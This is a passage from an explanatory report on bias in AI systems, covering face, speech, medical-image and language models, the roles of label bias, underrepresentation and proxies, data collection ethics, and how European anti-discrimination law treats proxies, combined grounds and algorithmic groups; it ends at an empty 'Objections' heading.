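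Police also use live systems, which scan people walking past a camera and alert officers to anyone on a watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers one of them. With a watchlist of 18,000 people and a threshold of 55, which some forces have used, the system recognised 89 percent of the volunteers on the watchlist who walked past. About one in 5,700 passes by people not on the list caused a false alert. The recognition rate was highest for Black men (94 percent) and lowest for white men (86 percent), but the gap could easily be chance. Rates varied slightly more by location, from 84 percent on a day in Oxford Street to 93 percent on a day at Piccadilly Circus.

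There were too few false alerts at that threshold to compare groups. Even with a watchlist ten times as long, only three volunteers triggered a false alert: an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. If every volunteer had the same risk, all three would be non-white about one time in five. At a threshold of 50, the differences in false alerts were statistically significant, and the worst-affected group had more than one false alert per 1,000 passes, the limit that police guidance suggests for most operations. The laboratory therefore calls the system equitable at 55 but not at 50. Any claim about whether a face recognition system is biased should include the threshold.

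All these tests need photographs of people whose sex, age and ethnicity are known, and researchers have often taken such pictures from the web without asking. In November 2025, Alice Xiang and colleagues at Sony published an alternative called FHIBE, with 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, all of whom had agreed to take part. Some of the models they tested were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she" and "her". Using the dataset's detailed labels, the researchers traced part of this gap to women's more varied hairstyles, which suggests that adding a wider range of hairstyles would be a more precise remedy than adding more women. The dataset has an average of only 24 people per country or territory, so it is better suited to comparing large groups than individual countries.

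### Speech recognition

Speech researchers usually measure the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts for every 100 words spoken. In *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average error rate was 35 percent for the Black speakers and 19 percent for the white speakers.

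The gap was just as large when people from both groups said identical phrases, so it came from pronunciation rather than unfamiliar grammar or vocabulary. Koenecke and colleagues suspected a shortage of Black speakers in the training data, but they couldn't retrain commercial products to check. Their white speakers all came from California and their Black speakers from the eastern United States, so some of the gap may reflect region.

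Those five systems are long out of date, but newer ones have the same problem. In *Modeling Gender and Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Camille Harris and colleagues (2024) tested newer open models and found more errors for minority dialects, including African American English, than for Standard American English.

Comparisons across languages give stronger hints about the cause, because the amount of training data varies so much. When OpenAI released its speech model Whisper in 2022, Alec Radford and colleagues found that error rates across languages roughly halved with each sixteenfold increase in hours of training audio. Some languages, such as Hebrew and Korean, did worse than this trend predicted, possibly because they are unlike the languages that dominate the data. Similarly, Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) reports that its system gets fewer than 10 percent of characters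 wrong in 78 percent of more than 1,600 languages, but in only 36 percent of those with the least recorded speech.

In a 2021 experiment with recordings of English audiobooks, Mahault Garnerin and colleagues built three training sets that differed only in the proportion of speech from men and women. That proportion had fairly little effect on the system's results, which depended more on how well the particular voices in training matched the voices in the test. This is compatible with the findings on dialect, because a model trained on many women's voices, or even many men's, may have learned most of what it needs to transcribe another woman, but little that helps with an accent missing from its training data.

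### Medical images

The clearest experiment on the effect of group shares used chest X-rays. In *Gender Imbalance in Medical Imaging Datasets Produces Biased Classifiers for Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (2020), Agostina Larrazabal and colleagues trained models on two large public collections, setting the share of women in the training data to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent and keeping everything else the same. Models trained on only one sex did worse on the other. Even with a 25 to 75 split, average performance for the smaller group was significantly lower than with equal numbers.

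This shows that representation can cause a gap, but not that it causes most of the gaps hospitals see today. The largest effects came from leaving one sex out entirely, and real X-ray collections are seldom that lopsided. In more recent experiments by Alloula and colleagues, balancing two large radiology models by sex changed little, which fits this reading.

Newer models still have gaps between groups. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging*, tested models that learn from X-rays together with radiologists' written reports. Across five datasets from different parts of the world, the models missed disease in disadvantaged groups more often than radiologists did, and the problem was worse for people in more than one of these groups, such as Black women. They tested existing models, so they did not establish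 how much of the gap came from each group's share of the training data.

Wrong diagnoses in the training data could produce the same pattern even if every group were well represented. To test this, Jones and Glocker marked a random 25 percent of one group's sick patients as healthy in each of eleven combinations of an image collection and a characteristic such as age or race. They trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, then tested all of them on correct labels.

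The loss of accuracy depended on how easily a model could tell the groups apart. On a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1, models scored about 0.94 or 0.95 at recognising race from chest X-rays, and 0.89 at telling lighter from darker skin in skin photographs. The five combinations that scored below 0.9 all used skin or eye images. Accuracy didn't fall significantly in any of them, because the models could learn the correct rule from the group with accurate labels. In the six chest X-ray combinations, which all scored above 0.9, the mislabelled group generally lost more accuracy the easier it was to identify. In one of these, men lost accuracy too, although only the women's labels were wrong. Jones and Glocker think the model had learned a separate rule for each sex and so had fewer examples for each.

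A gap on chest X-rays could therefore come from missing patients, missed diagnoses or both, and counting the patients in each group won't reveal which. (A widely used American health algorithm had a related fault: it treated past spending on a patient as a measure of medical need.)

For skin disease, Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) assembled 656 photographs with diagnoses confirmed by laboratory tests and found that three existing algorithms did worse on dark skin than on light. Further training on these photographs closed the gap. The photographs added uncommon diseases as well as more dark skin, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

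### Language models

Language models learn mainly from text, much of it from the web, where languages are very unevenly represented. English makes up a little over 40 percent of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. Hindi, which has more than 600 million speakers, makes up about 0.2 percent, and Yoruba, which has tens of millions of speakers in West Africa, makes up less than 0.01 percent.

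English dialects are harder to count because software that sorts web pages by language labels them all as English. *Data Caricatures* (Deas et al., 2025) searched twelve open training collections for African American English. In all twelve, it was scarcer than the size of the community would suggest, and in one it made up only 0.007 percent of the documents. Most of the automatic filters that developers use to remove low-quality text were also more likely to keep mainstream white English than African American English, which can widen a gap that already exists on the web.

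The gap in results between languages is much smaller than the gap in the amount of text. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 correctly answered about 90 percent of the questions on a translated multiple-choice test of general knowledge in most of the languages tested, including Hindi and Bengali, but 88 percent in Swahili and about 81 percent in Yoruba. Developers have released several generations of models since, so these figures may well overstate the gap today. However, a multiple-choice test measures whether a model understands Yoruba and gives little evidence of how well it writes the language.

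In *One Language, Many Gaps*, Fangru Lin and colleagues (2025) paid speakers of African American English to rewrite more than 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic and programming without changing the answers. Almost all the models they tested did significantly worse on the rewritten problems. Because the models were given the same problems in both versions, the gap can't be explained by one group asking harder questions. The study doesn't establish whether more text in the dialect would fix the problem, and newer versions of the models have since been released.

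Researchers can't afford to retrain the largest models with different mixes of languages, but they can retrain small ones. For *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Tyler Chang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 10,000 small models on over 250 languages, varying how much text each model received in a given language and in others. For languages with little text, adding a moderate amount of text from other languages helped as much as increasing the language's own text by up to a third, and similar languages helped most. For languages with plenty of text, adding other languages made the models perform worse. Text from speakers of similar languages can therefore benefit speakers of a small language, within limits.

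It is hard for outsiders to tell whether this holds for the largest commercial models. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. The developers' reporting on bias was sparse and declining. Outsiders covered bias and differences in performance more widely and rigorously, but only the developers can say with authority where their training data came from. In interviews, developers said that such disclosures get low priority unless they help sell the product or a rule requires them.

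## Does adding data from the missing group solve the problem?

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Marina Ceccon and colleagues tested the reverse by removing a disadvantaged group from the training data and then testing the models on data that still included it. If scarcity harms a group, complete absence should harm it most. For comparison, they kept the group in and introduced label bias by changing some or all of its positive outcomes to negative ones. On chest X-rays, for example, this meant marking sick women as healthy.

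The table gives the gap in true positive rate in percentage points, averaged over ten runs. The last column shows how well a model could predict group membership from the other features, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset and positive outcome | Disadvantaged group | Original data | Group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | Guessing the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
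| Adult: high income | Women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Adult: high income | Unmarried people | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| Compas: no reoffending | Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Crime: low violent crime | Non-white communities | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
| Folktables: employed | Non-white people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
| German: good credit risk | People aged 25 or under | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
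| NIH: disease on chest X-ray | Women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k: skin tumour | People with the darkest skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |

In six of the eight comparisons, removing the group from the training data changed the gap by five points or less. On the NIH X-rays, the gap rose from 1 point to 6 when the training data included no women, but to 48 when all the women's positive labels were wrong.

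The clearest exception is women in the Adult dataset, which comes from the American census. Removing them raised the gap from 8 points to 21, and from 10 to 30 with a more flexible model. But removing only 80 percent of the women left the gap at 9 points, so the remaining fifth provided almost all the benefit of including women. Mislabelling one in five high-earning women did as much damage as leaving out every woman.

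The gap for unmarried people shrank when they were left out of the training data, probably because they earn less on average than married people. About 45 percent of the married people in the data earned over $50,000, but only 7 percent of the unmarried. A model trained on both groups learned that unmarried people rarely earn that much, and it recognised only 29 percent of those who did. A model trained only on married people recognised 37 percent. Removing a group therefore takes away information about its members, but can also stop the model from lowering its predictions for them because of their group's average. If the gap stays the same, both effects may still be large and cancel each other out.

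### Why proxies make label bias worse

Jones and Glocker use a standard formula to show how a model combines what it learns about different groups:

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) · p(a | x)

Here x is a person's recorded features, y is the outcome, and a is the group. The factor p(a | x) is the probability that someone with those features belongs to group a. Strong proxies for the group push this probability towards 0 or 1, so the model can apply a separate rule to each group.

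Suppose 80 percent of loan applicants with a certain income and level of debt repay, whichever group they belong to. The lender's records wrongly list a quarter of the repayers in group B as defaulters, so B's recorded repayment rate is 60 percent. The lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 75 percent.

| Training data | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Result |
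|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody from B | 80% | 80% | Approves both |
| 20% from B, no proxies | 76% | 76% | Approves both |
| 50% from B, no proxies | 70% | 70% | Refuses both |
| Some from B, strong proxies | 80% | 60% | Refuses only B |

Without proxies for group membership, the errors in B's records lower everyone's score, and balancing the data makes this worse. The errors lower only B's scores when the proxies are strong.

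The experiments mostly fit this pattern. Label bias widened the gap most in datasets where a model could easily infer the group. In Compas and Folktables, where the proxies were weak, the gap hardly grew even when all the group's positive labels were wrong. But a gap can stay small because the model gets worse for both groups. In Compas, the share of non-reoffenders the model correctly identified fell from 85 to 22 percent among white defendants, and from 68 to 7 percent among Black defendants. Another type of model identified none in either group, so its gap was zero.

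Ceccon and colleagues also removed the strongest proxies one at a time, which reduced the effect of label bias on the gap. For unmarried people in the Adult data, removing only the strongest proxy narrowed the gap considerably. But the labels were still wrong. As the loan example shows, removing proxies can spread the harm to other people without ending it.

They conclude that if a group's labels are even slightly biased, it may be better to leave the group out of training. With 20 percent of positive labels flipped, the gap was smaller when the group was left out in six of the eight comparisons. However, the difference was larger than one standard deviation only for unmarried people, and leaving them out had narrowed the gap even with the original labels. For women in the NIH data and Black defendants in Compas, including the group still seemed to help slightly. These results are good evidence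 that mislabelled data can cancel the benefit of including a group, but they only weakly support leaving any group out.

### How far the result goes

Five of the seven datasets are tables, and the main results for them come from logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted features. Such a simple model has little to learn, so data from the majority may be enough to train it. Some of the datasets are also too small to support firm conclusions. In the German credit data, the original 7-point gap had a standard deviation of 13 points between runs, so the experiment could easily have missed a real change of several points.

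A more serious problem is that the "unbiased" test data are random samples of the original data, with the original labels. Software extracted the NIH labels from radiologists' reports. If radiologists miss a disease more often in women, a model that misses the same cases will look accurate. The experiments measure the effect of adding label errors, but not the effect of errors already in the original labels.

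Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their findings as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend using scarce, carefully labelled records from disadvantaged groups mainly for testing.

### Why the mix matters in some studies

The chest X-ray experiment by Larrazabal and colleagues found a clear effect of the proportion of women in the training data. Other work on medical images suggests that the effect of the training mix depends on the characteristic, even with the same kind of model and data. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) drew training sets with different mixes of sex and age from a collection of 35,884 skin images, then tested the models on balanced data. Differences in performance between men and women came mainly from the training mix, but the models did best on younger patients whatever the mix.

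*A systematic study of race and sex bias* (2022) examined models that outline the heart on scans. Raising the share of minority races in the training data to half improved overall scores, but changing the proportion of women made no significant difference.

Observational studies can't establish what causes a performance gap between groups. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a model did better on men than women (0.853 against 0.798 on the same scale) in a collection with 65.6 percent men. Having fewer women in the data could explain the gap, but women's X-rays may also be harder to read. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) points out that the shadow of the breast can hide part of the lung, which makes the task harder for radiologists too. It also describes an analysis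 suggesting that biology may not be the main cause of the gap, and that label errors or recording quality could matter more.

Alloula and colleagues offer the best explanation so far for these mixed results. They hypothesize that a group's share of the training data matters when the model represents that group's members distinctly. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not its final round of training included any. A skin-image model was almost 10 percent less accurate on images from one source when it was trained without any from that source.

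Alloula and colleagues tested whether the separation between groups in a model's representations causes accuracy to depend on a group's share of the training data. They trained a model to represent groups more similarly. The separation fell by about 13 percent, and the group's share stopped affecting accuracy. This supports the hypothesis only weakly, because the share's effect had been very small to begin with.

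The hypothesis can also explain why women's absence from the NIH data did limited harm. If the signs of disease are mostly the same in both sexes, a model can learn most of what it needs to detect disease in women from men's X-rays.

### When the system predicts the wrong thing

Accurate labels can still harm a group if they record the wrong thing. American health systems use software to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores that one widely used program gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3 percent. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

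The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and Black and white patients with the same score had about the same costs. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers that come with poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' own biases. Accurate cost forecasts therefore underestimated Black patients' needs, even though race was not an input. Adding more records from Black patients would not have fixed this, because those records would also have shown lower costs.

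Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a system without this fault. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

Changing what a real model predicted had a smaller effect. In new models trained on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group if the model predicted costs, and 26.7 percent if it predicted active chronic illnesses. The patients chosen by predicted illness accounted for more of the illness but a smaller share of total spending (12.1 percent instead of 16.5), which matters to an insurer that wants the program to save money.

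The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that used the same patients and features but predicted a combination of health and cost. Under the original version, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with equal scores. The new target cut this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

Human review had made much less difference. Doctors could consider lower-scoring patients for the program, but 19.2 percent of the patients who enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

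### Rebalancing the data

Developers who can't get new records can change how much the existing ones count. Resampling means repeating records from a small group or discarding records from a large one. Reweighting leaves the records unchanged but counts errors on the small group more heavily. *MultiFair* (2025) reports that discarding records worked slightly worse than repeating them in tests on medical images. Neither resampling nor reweighting adds information about the group, which is why copying English learners' answers helped so little in the science-test experiment. Alloula and colleagues cite several studies in which balancing the data greatly improved fairness, and several in which it did nothing or made things worse.

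Worst-group training gives extra weight to the group that currently has the highest error. It resembles the remedy Hashimoto and colleagues tried for autocomplete, but here developers name the groups first. It relies on extra weight helping the group, but Alloula and colleagues found that results for some badly served groups hardly improved as their share of the data grew.

Some methods try to stop a model from using information about the group. Raumanns and colleagues trained models while penalising features that revealed a patient's sex. This narrowed or removed the gap when the training data were balanced or mostly female, but had little effect when they were mostly male. Jones and Glocker prove that if the test data have the same pattern as the training data, removing group information from a model that would otherwise use it also removes something useful for prediction. Removing that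 information makes sense only if the pattern is misleading and won't hold where people use the system.

A system that looks fair in testing may also stop being fair when used elsewhere. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) reports that methods of this kind reduced fairness gaps with little loss of performance on data similar to the training data. But the models that best balanced fairness and performance on that data often lost their advantage on other datasets.

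### Closing a gap by making someone worse off

Jones and Glocker warn of "levelling down", in which a method reduces a gap by harming the group that had better results. This can happen even when the method chooses which data to collect. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents AEquity, a tool that uses a small sample to recommend balancing the groups, collecting mainly from one of them, or changing the label. AEquity trains a small network to compress and reconstruct the records, and estimates from the learning curve how hard each group is to learn.

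On chest X-rays, following the tool's advice reduced the difference between Black and white patients by 29 to 96.5 percent, depending on the diagnosis. The difference shrank in different ways for different diagnoses, as the separate scores for three of the nine show, again on the scale from 0.5 to 1.

| Diagnosis | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
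| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Pneumonia | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Consolidation (fluid or other material in the lung) | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

For atelectasis, results improved a lot for Black patients and did not get worse for white patients. For pneumonia, the gap shrank because white patients' results got worse, and for consolidation, results got worse for both groups. With a larger and more accurate model, following the tool's advice clearly improved Black patients' results for pneumonia but worsened them for atelectasis. The best choice of data therefore depends on the model as well as the group.

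Making one group worse off is sometimes unavoidable. The hospital program had limited places, so giving more of them to sicker Black patients meant giving fewer to healthier white patients. Diagnosis is different, because missing a white patient's pneumonia doesn't help a Black patient. Chen and colleagues object for similar reasons to methods that equalise errors by randomly changing some predictions. They call this ethically unjustifiable in tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is. Anyone who reports a smaller gap between groups should also report each group's results before and after the change.

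### Synthetic data

Developers can also generate artificial records for scarce groups. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) describes a system that generates chest X-rays for chosen combinations of age, sex and race. Classifiers trained with these images did better than classifiers trained with images from an earlier generator. Across 48 training set-ups, the median improvement was positive for all ten sex, race and age groups. This shows progress in generating images, but it doesn't show that artificial X-rays can replace real ones, because the comparison was with another generator.

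Some evidence suggests that synthetic images can help when used alongside real data. Raumanns and colleagues cite work by Ktena and colleagues (2024) in which synthetic images improved fairness on tissue samples, chest X-rays and skin images. But a generator trained on images of few people from a group has to fill the gaps with patterns from other groups. If a disease looks different in that group, the synthetic images may leave out the differences the classifier needs to learn. Gulamali and colleagues warn that models can deteriorate when developers train them repeatedly on generated data.

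### What collection asks of people

Collecting real data depends on people agreeing to provide them, and people in badly served groups often have good reasons to refuse. Obermeyer and colleagues mention research linking Black Americans' distrust of the health system to the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that such a history makes targeted collection ethically difficult, even when the aim is to reduce bias.

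Collecting data to better represent a group can still exploit its members. In 2019 Google wanted face scans from a wider range of people so that its phones would recognise dark-skinned users better. The New York Daily News reported that contractors had targeted homeless Black people in Atlanta, offering them five-dollar gift cards, and that some workers said their managers had told them to hide that they were recording faces. Google suspended the collection.

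People who consent to one use of their data have not agreed to every other use. Members of the Havasupai, a small Native American tribe in Arizona, gave blood for what they understood to be diabetes research. Researchers at Arizona State University also used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins, and the research on origins conflicted with the tribe's own account. The university settled with the tribe in 2010. Some of the harm fell on the tribe as a whole, so getting each donor's consent to the additional studies would not have fully addressed it.

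Small groups also face a greater privacy risk. If a dataset includes only 20 people from a group, an age and a district may be enough to identify one of them. Collecting data from more members makes each one harder to identify, but exposes more of them to the risk. In the earlier town example, the formula for dividing the collection budget would make members of the smallest group almost seven times as likely as members of the largest to have their data collected.

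It also matters who benefits. Recognising Black faces more accurately reduces false matches but makes the technology more useful for watching Black people. One answer is for the group to control its own data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected more than 300 hours of Māori speech from volunteers in ten days and built its own speech recognition system. It allows others to use the data only under a licence meant to ensure that Māori benefit.

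### When more data helps

Before asking people for more data, a developer can use the records it already has to check whether they are likely to help.

The labels have to be accurate, and they have to measure the outcome that matters. The lender could ask experienced staff to re-examine 50 outcomes from each group. If they find many more mistakes in group B, the lender should correct those labels before collecting more data. It should also check whether the outcome means the same thing in both groups. Spending on care, for example, did not mean the same thing for Black and white patients.

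For more data to help, the model's errors for group B must also still be falling as B's data grow. The lender can check this with a simple version of the test Chen and colleagues used, by training the model on half of B's records, then on all of them, and comparing the errors for B on separate test data. If the error barely changes, the lender probably needs a new feature or a different kind of model. Repeating the comparison with different halves would show whether an apparent improvement was due to chance.

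New records help most if they give the model information that the majority's records don't. Alloula and colleagues' measure of how differently a model represents two groups can give an early indication of this, as it did for the large radiology models. The measure is less reliable for very small groups.

Finally, the new records have to resemble the cases the system will be used on. When Raumanns and colleagues tested their skin models on smartphone photographs from Brazil and on a separate collection from Italy, both the models' performance and the differences between groups changed. A clinic that plans to use smartphone photographs may therefore gain more from a few hundred of its own, with confirmed diagnoses, than from thousands of specialist images of the same group.

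## What is a new ground of discrimination, and does the law cover it?

All the groups discussed so far (women, Black patients and English learners) had names before anyone measured how a system treated them. But *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) describes how some Dutch car insurers charged customers more if their flat number included a letter, such as 4A or 20C. The insurers presumably did this because past customers in such flats had more accidents. No anti-discrimination law mentions flat numbers. If the surcharge is unfair, the flat number is a new ground of discrimination, a basis for unfair disadvantage that existing lists of protected grounds do not name.

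Whether existing law can help these customers depends on who they are. If most of them belong to an ethnic minority, the flat number is a proxy for a protected ground, as a dialect can be. If the surcharge falls mainly on older migrant women, it involves a combination of protected grounds. If the customers are a cross-section of the population, they are an algorithmic group, linked only by the letter in their address.

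These cases can look the same from inside a company. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine an electricity supplier that finds that 5 percent of customers with a certain model of car, a certain postcode and a birth year between 1981 and 1987 disappear, leaving unpaid bills that average €1,000. The supplier then demands a €1,000 deposit from everyone who fits this description, and €100 from their neighbours. In one version of the example, 90 percent of the people who fit have dark skin, so a customer could claim indirect discrimination. In the other, they have the same ethnic mix as the whole country, and the claim fails. Both versions have the same rule and put the same burden on the 95 percent who would have paid their bills.

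Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius admit that the second version is far-fetched, because the two kinds of harm overlap in practice. Poorer customers, for example, often belong to ethnic minorities. Wachter argues in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* that algorithmic groups rarely match protected ones. This disagreement is empirical, so legal argument can't settle it. The more often the groups overlap, the more cases existing law can cover once someone has measured who is affected.

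### When using a proxy is direct discrimination

Claims about proxies are usually brought as indirect discrimination, which a company can try to justify. For example, a ride-hailing firm might admit that its face check fails more often for some ethnic groups, but argue that no other check would keep passengers safe. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* that using certain proxies is direct discrimination under EU law, which a company generally cannot justify. They draw on the *Dekker* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated a decision based on pregnancy as a decision based on sex because the two are inextricably linked.

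A proposed test for discrimination by proxy has two parts. "Proxy capacity" means the system contains a criterion, or a combination of criteria, linked to a protected characteristic. "Proxy use" means the system applies the criterion or combination and treats someone less favourably as a result. The test requires both. For example, a photograph usually reveals skin colour, but a system that processes photographs doesn't necessarily use skin colour to anyone's disadvantage.

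It is unclear how close the link has to be. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that the court has decided such cases intuitively and not always consistently. Some of the models described earlier could predict a person's group almost perfectly from other features, but a strong correlation is not the same as an inextricable link. Dialect probably isn't inextricably linked to race either, since many Black Americans don't speak African American English and some other people do. A claim about dialect would therefore more likely allege indirect discrimination, and the company could try to justify its practice.

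### Combinations of protected grounds

In the *Parris* case, a man wanted his civil partner to receive a survivor's pension. The pension rules required them to have formed the partnership before he turned 60, but civil partnerships did not yet exist in law then. The rule therefore excluded gay men of his generation. The Court of Justice found no discrimination based on either sexual orientation or age alone, and held that combining the two created "no new category of discrimination".

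This approach can miss a serious disadvantage. Suppose an employment agency has 1,000 jobseekers, including 500 women, 300 older people and 200 migrants. It offers training to half of the 1,000, but to only 5 of the 20 who are older migrant women.

| Group | Offered training | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 49% | 50% |
| Older people | 48% | 50% |
| Migrants | 47.5% | 50% |
| Older migrant women | 25% | 50% |

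In this invented example, a court that examined sex, age and origin one at a time would find almost no evidence of discrimination. The problem is realistic, however. *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025), a report for the Council of Europe, cites a prototype that the Austrian employment agency built to predict jobseekers' prospects. Researchers found that it discriminated against single mothers and people with a migration background, among others.

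Legislators have gone a little further than the court. The EU's 2023 directive on pay transparency recognises discrimination based on sex combined with another protected ground, but only for pay. Britain's provision on combined characteristics, which is not in force, would cover only two of the three characteristics that define older migrant women.

### Closed and open lists

Whether the law covers a group with no link to any protected ground depends mostly on how the law's list of grounds is worded. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius distinguish closed lists, which only legislators can extend, from fully open rules, which promise equal treatment without naming any grounds. Hybrid rules, in between, name some grounds as examples. In Europe, the main contrast is between the EU's equality directives and Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

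| | EU equality directives | Article 14 of the Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Sex, race, language, property, birth and several more, "or other status" |
| Can courts add grounds? | No | Yes, if they resemble the named ones |
| Who has to comply? | Companies and public bodies | States, which may also have to protect people from companies |
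| Where does it apply? | Work, and for some grounds also goods and services | Wherever another Convention right is involved |
| Possible defences | For direct discrimination, mostly a fixed list; for indirect discrimination, any proportionate justification | Any objective and reasonable justification |

The Court of Justice has refused to add new grounds to the directives' list, including sickness in *Chacón Navas* and obesity in *Kaltoft*, although obesity can count as a disability in some circumstances. In *Coleman* it protected a mother whose employer had treated her badly because of her child's disability, but stressed that the list of grounds was exhaustive. The Court is therefore very unlikely to add a characteristic such as a person's flat number.

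Article 14 is more promising, but the European Court of Human Rights interprets "other status" in light of the examples the article lists, so the phrase doesn't cover every difference in treatment. In 2010 the court accepted country of residence as a status in a case about British pensioners living abroad, though the pensioners lost. Protocol 12, an additional agreement, removes the need to show that another Convention right is involved, but it binds only the states that have ratified it.

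Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius recommend a hybrid list for algorithmic decisions, combined with a similar list of example justifications. Under such a law, a driver could challenge the use of a postcode or make of car directly, without first proving a link to ethnicity. Germany's Data Ethics Commission likewise urged legislators in 2019 to tackle discrimination based on group characteristics that the law doesn't protect. Courts could also come to treat poverty as a suspect ground, building on the Convention's existing references to "property" and "social origin". The case for poverty is stronger than the case for flat numbers or browsers, because a new ground has to resemble the existing ones, and poor people have a history of stigma and exclusion that users of a particular browser do not.

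Even an open list of protected grounds is little use to people who never find out how a system sorted them. Xenidis reports that when French campaigners asked for details of a system that scores welfare recipients for risk, the benefits agency released code from earlier models and partly redacted lists of variables. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and eased the burden of proof for victims.

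### Wachter's argument for protecting algorithmic groups

Wachter distinguishes algorithmic groups that people can understand, such as dog owners or video gamers, from those they can't. A system might, for instance, sort people by their mouse movements or by patterns in the words they use online. She then asks what makes a group worthy of protection, and finds four considerations in the legal literature:

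- whether people can change the characteristic, or should have to
- whether it is relevant to the decision
- whether the group has suffered oppression or stigma
- whether society recognises it as a group

Algorithmic groups usually do badly on this test. Dog owners chose to have a dog, and nobody has historically oppressed them. People with similar mouse movements don't know that they are a group.

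Sorting them doesn't seem to involve the usual moral wrong either. Philosophers disagree about what makes discrimination wrong, but Wachter finds that their accounts share the idea that some people treat others as inferior. A bank can rate dog owners lower without thinking they are inferior. Many scholars also think that anti-discrimination law exists to remove inequality between groups, which means comparing a group with one that is better off. There may be no such group if the system sorts people differently from month to month.

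Wachter concedes all this but argues that algorithmic groups deserve protection because they suffer the same harm. Anti-discrimination law secures access to education, work, loans, housing and healthcare, which people need to carry out their plans for their lives. They can plan only if the criteria for getting these things are stable, transparent and ethically acceptable, and have a proven or at least intuitive connection to the decision. Someone who knows that a bank looks at income and debt can pay off a credit card before applying.

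Automated sorting can remove this kind of control. People can't do anything about a criterion they don't know about or can't understand, just as they can't do anything about their age. Wachter calls the lack of control over such criteria "artificial immutability" and identifies five sources of it.

| Source | What it could mean for a loan applicant |
|---|---|
| Opacity | The bank doesn't disclose what data it uses |
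| Vagueness | The bank says that online behaviour counts, but not which behaviour is good |
| Instability | The criteria change before the applicant can adapt to them |
| Involuntariness and invisibility | The system records eye movements or clicks that the applicant doesn't control or notice |
| Lack of a social concept | The criterion is a pattern that no ordinary word describes |

Wachter therefore thinks that transparency isn't enough, and that decisions should generally rest on characteristics within a person's control. Her argument is convincing for eye movements but less so for browsers. She cites a report that job applicants did better if they applied through Chrome than through a default browser such as Internet Explorer. An applicant who knew this could switch in a minute, so transparency would solve the problem for them. It would probably also make the criterion useless, because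 the browser would no longer predict anything once everybody switched. Employers therefore have a reason to keep such criteria secret. Transparency helps less with flat numbers, since a customer who learns about the surcharge still has to move house to avoid it.

Monique Mann and Tobias Matzner, whom Wachter cites, use the term "emergent discrimination" in a 2019 article on the limits of data-protection and anti-discrimination law. They propose using intersectional and postcolonial theory, which starts with how disadvantages combine and where they come from. Wachter's theory depends mainly on whether an individual can control the criterion, so it is easier to apply to a group with no shared history, but it leaves out much of what makes poverty a more serious case than dog ownership.

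### Objections

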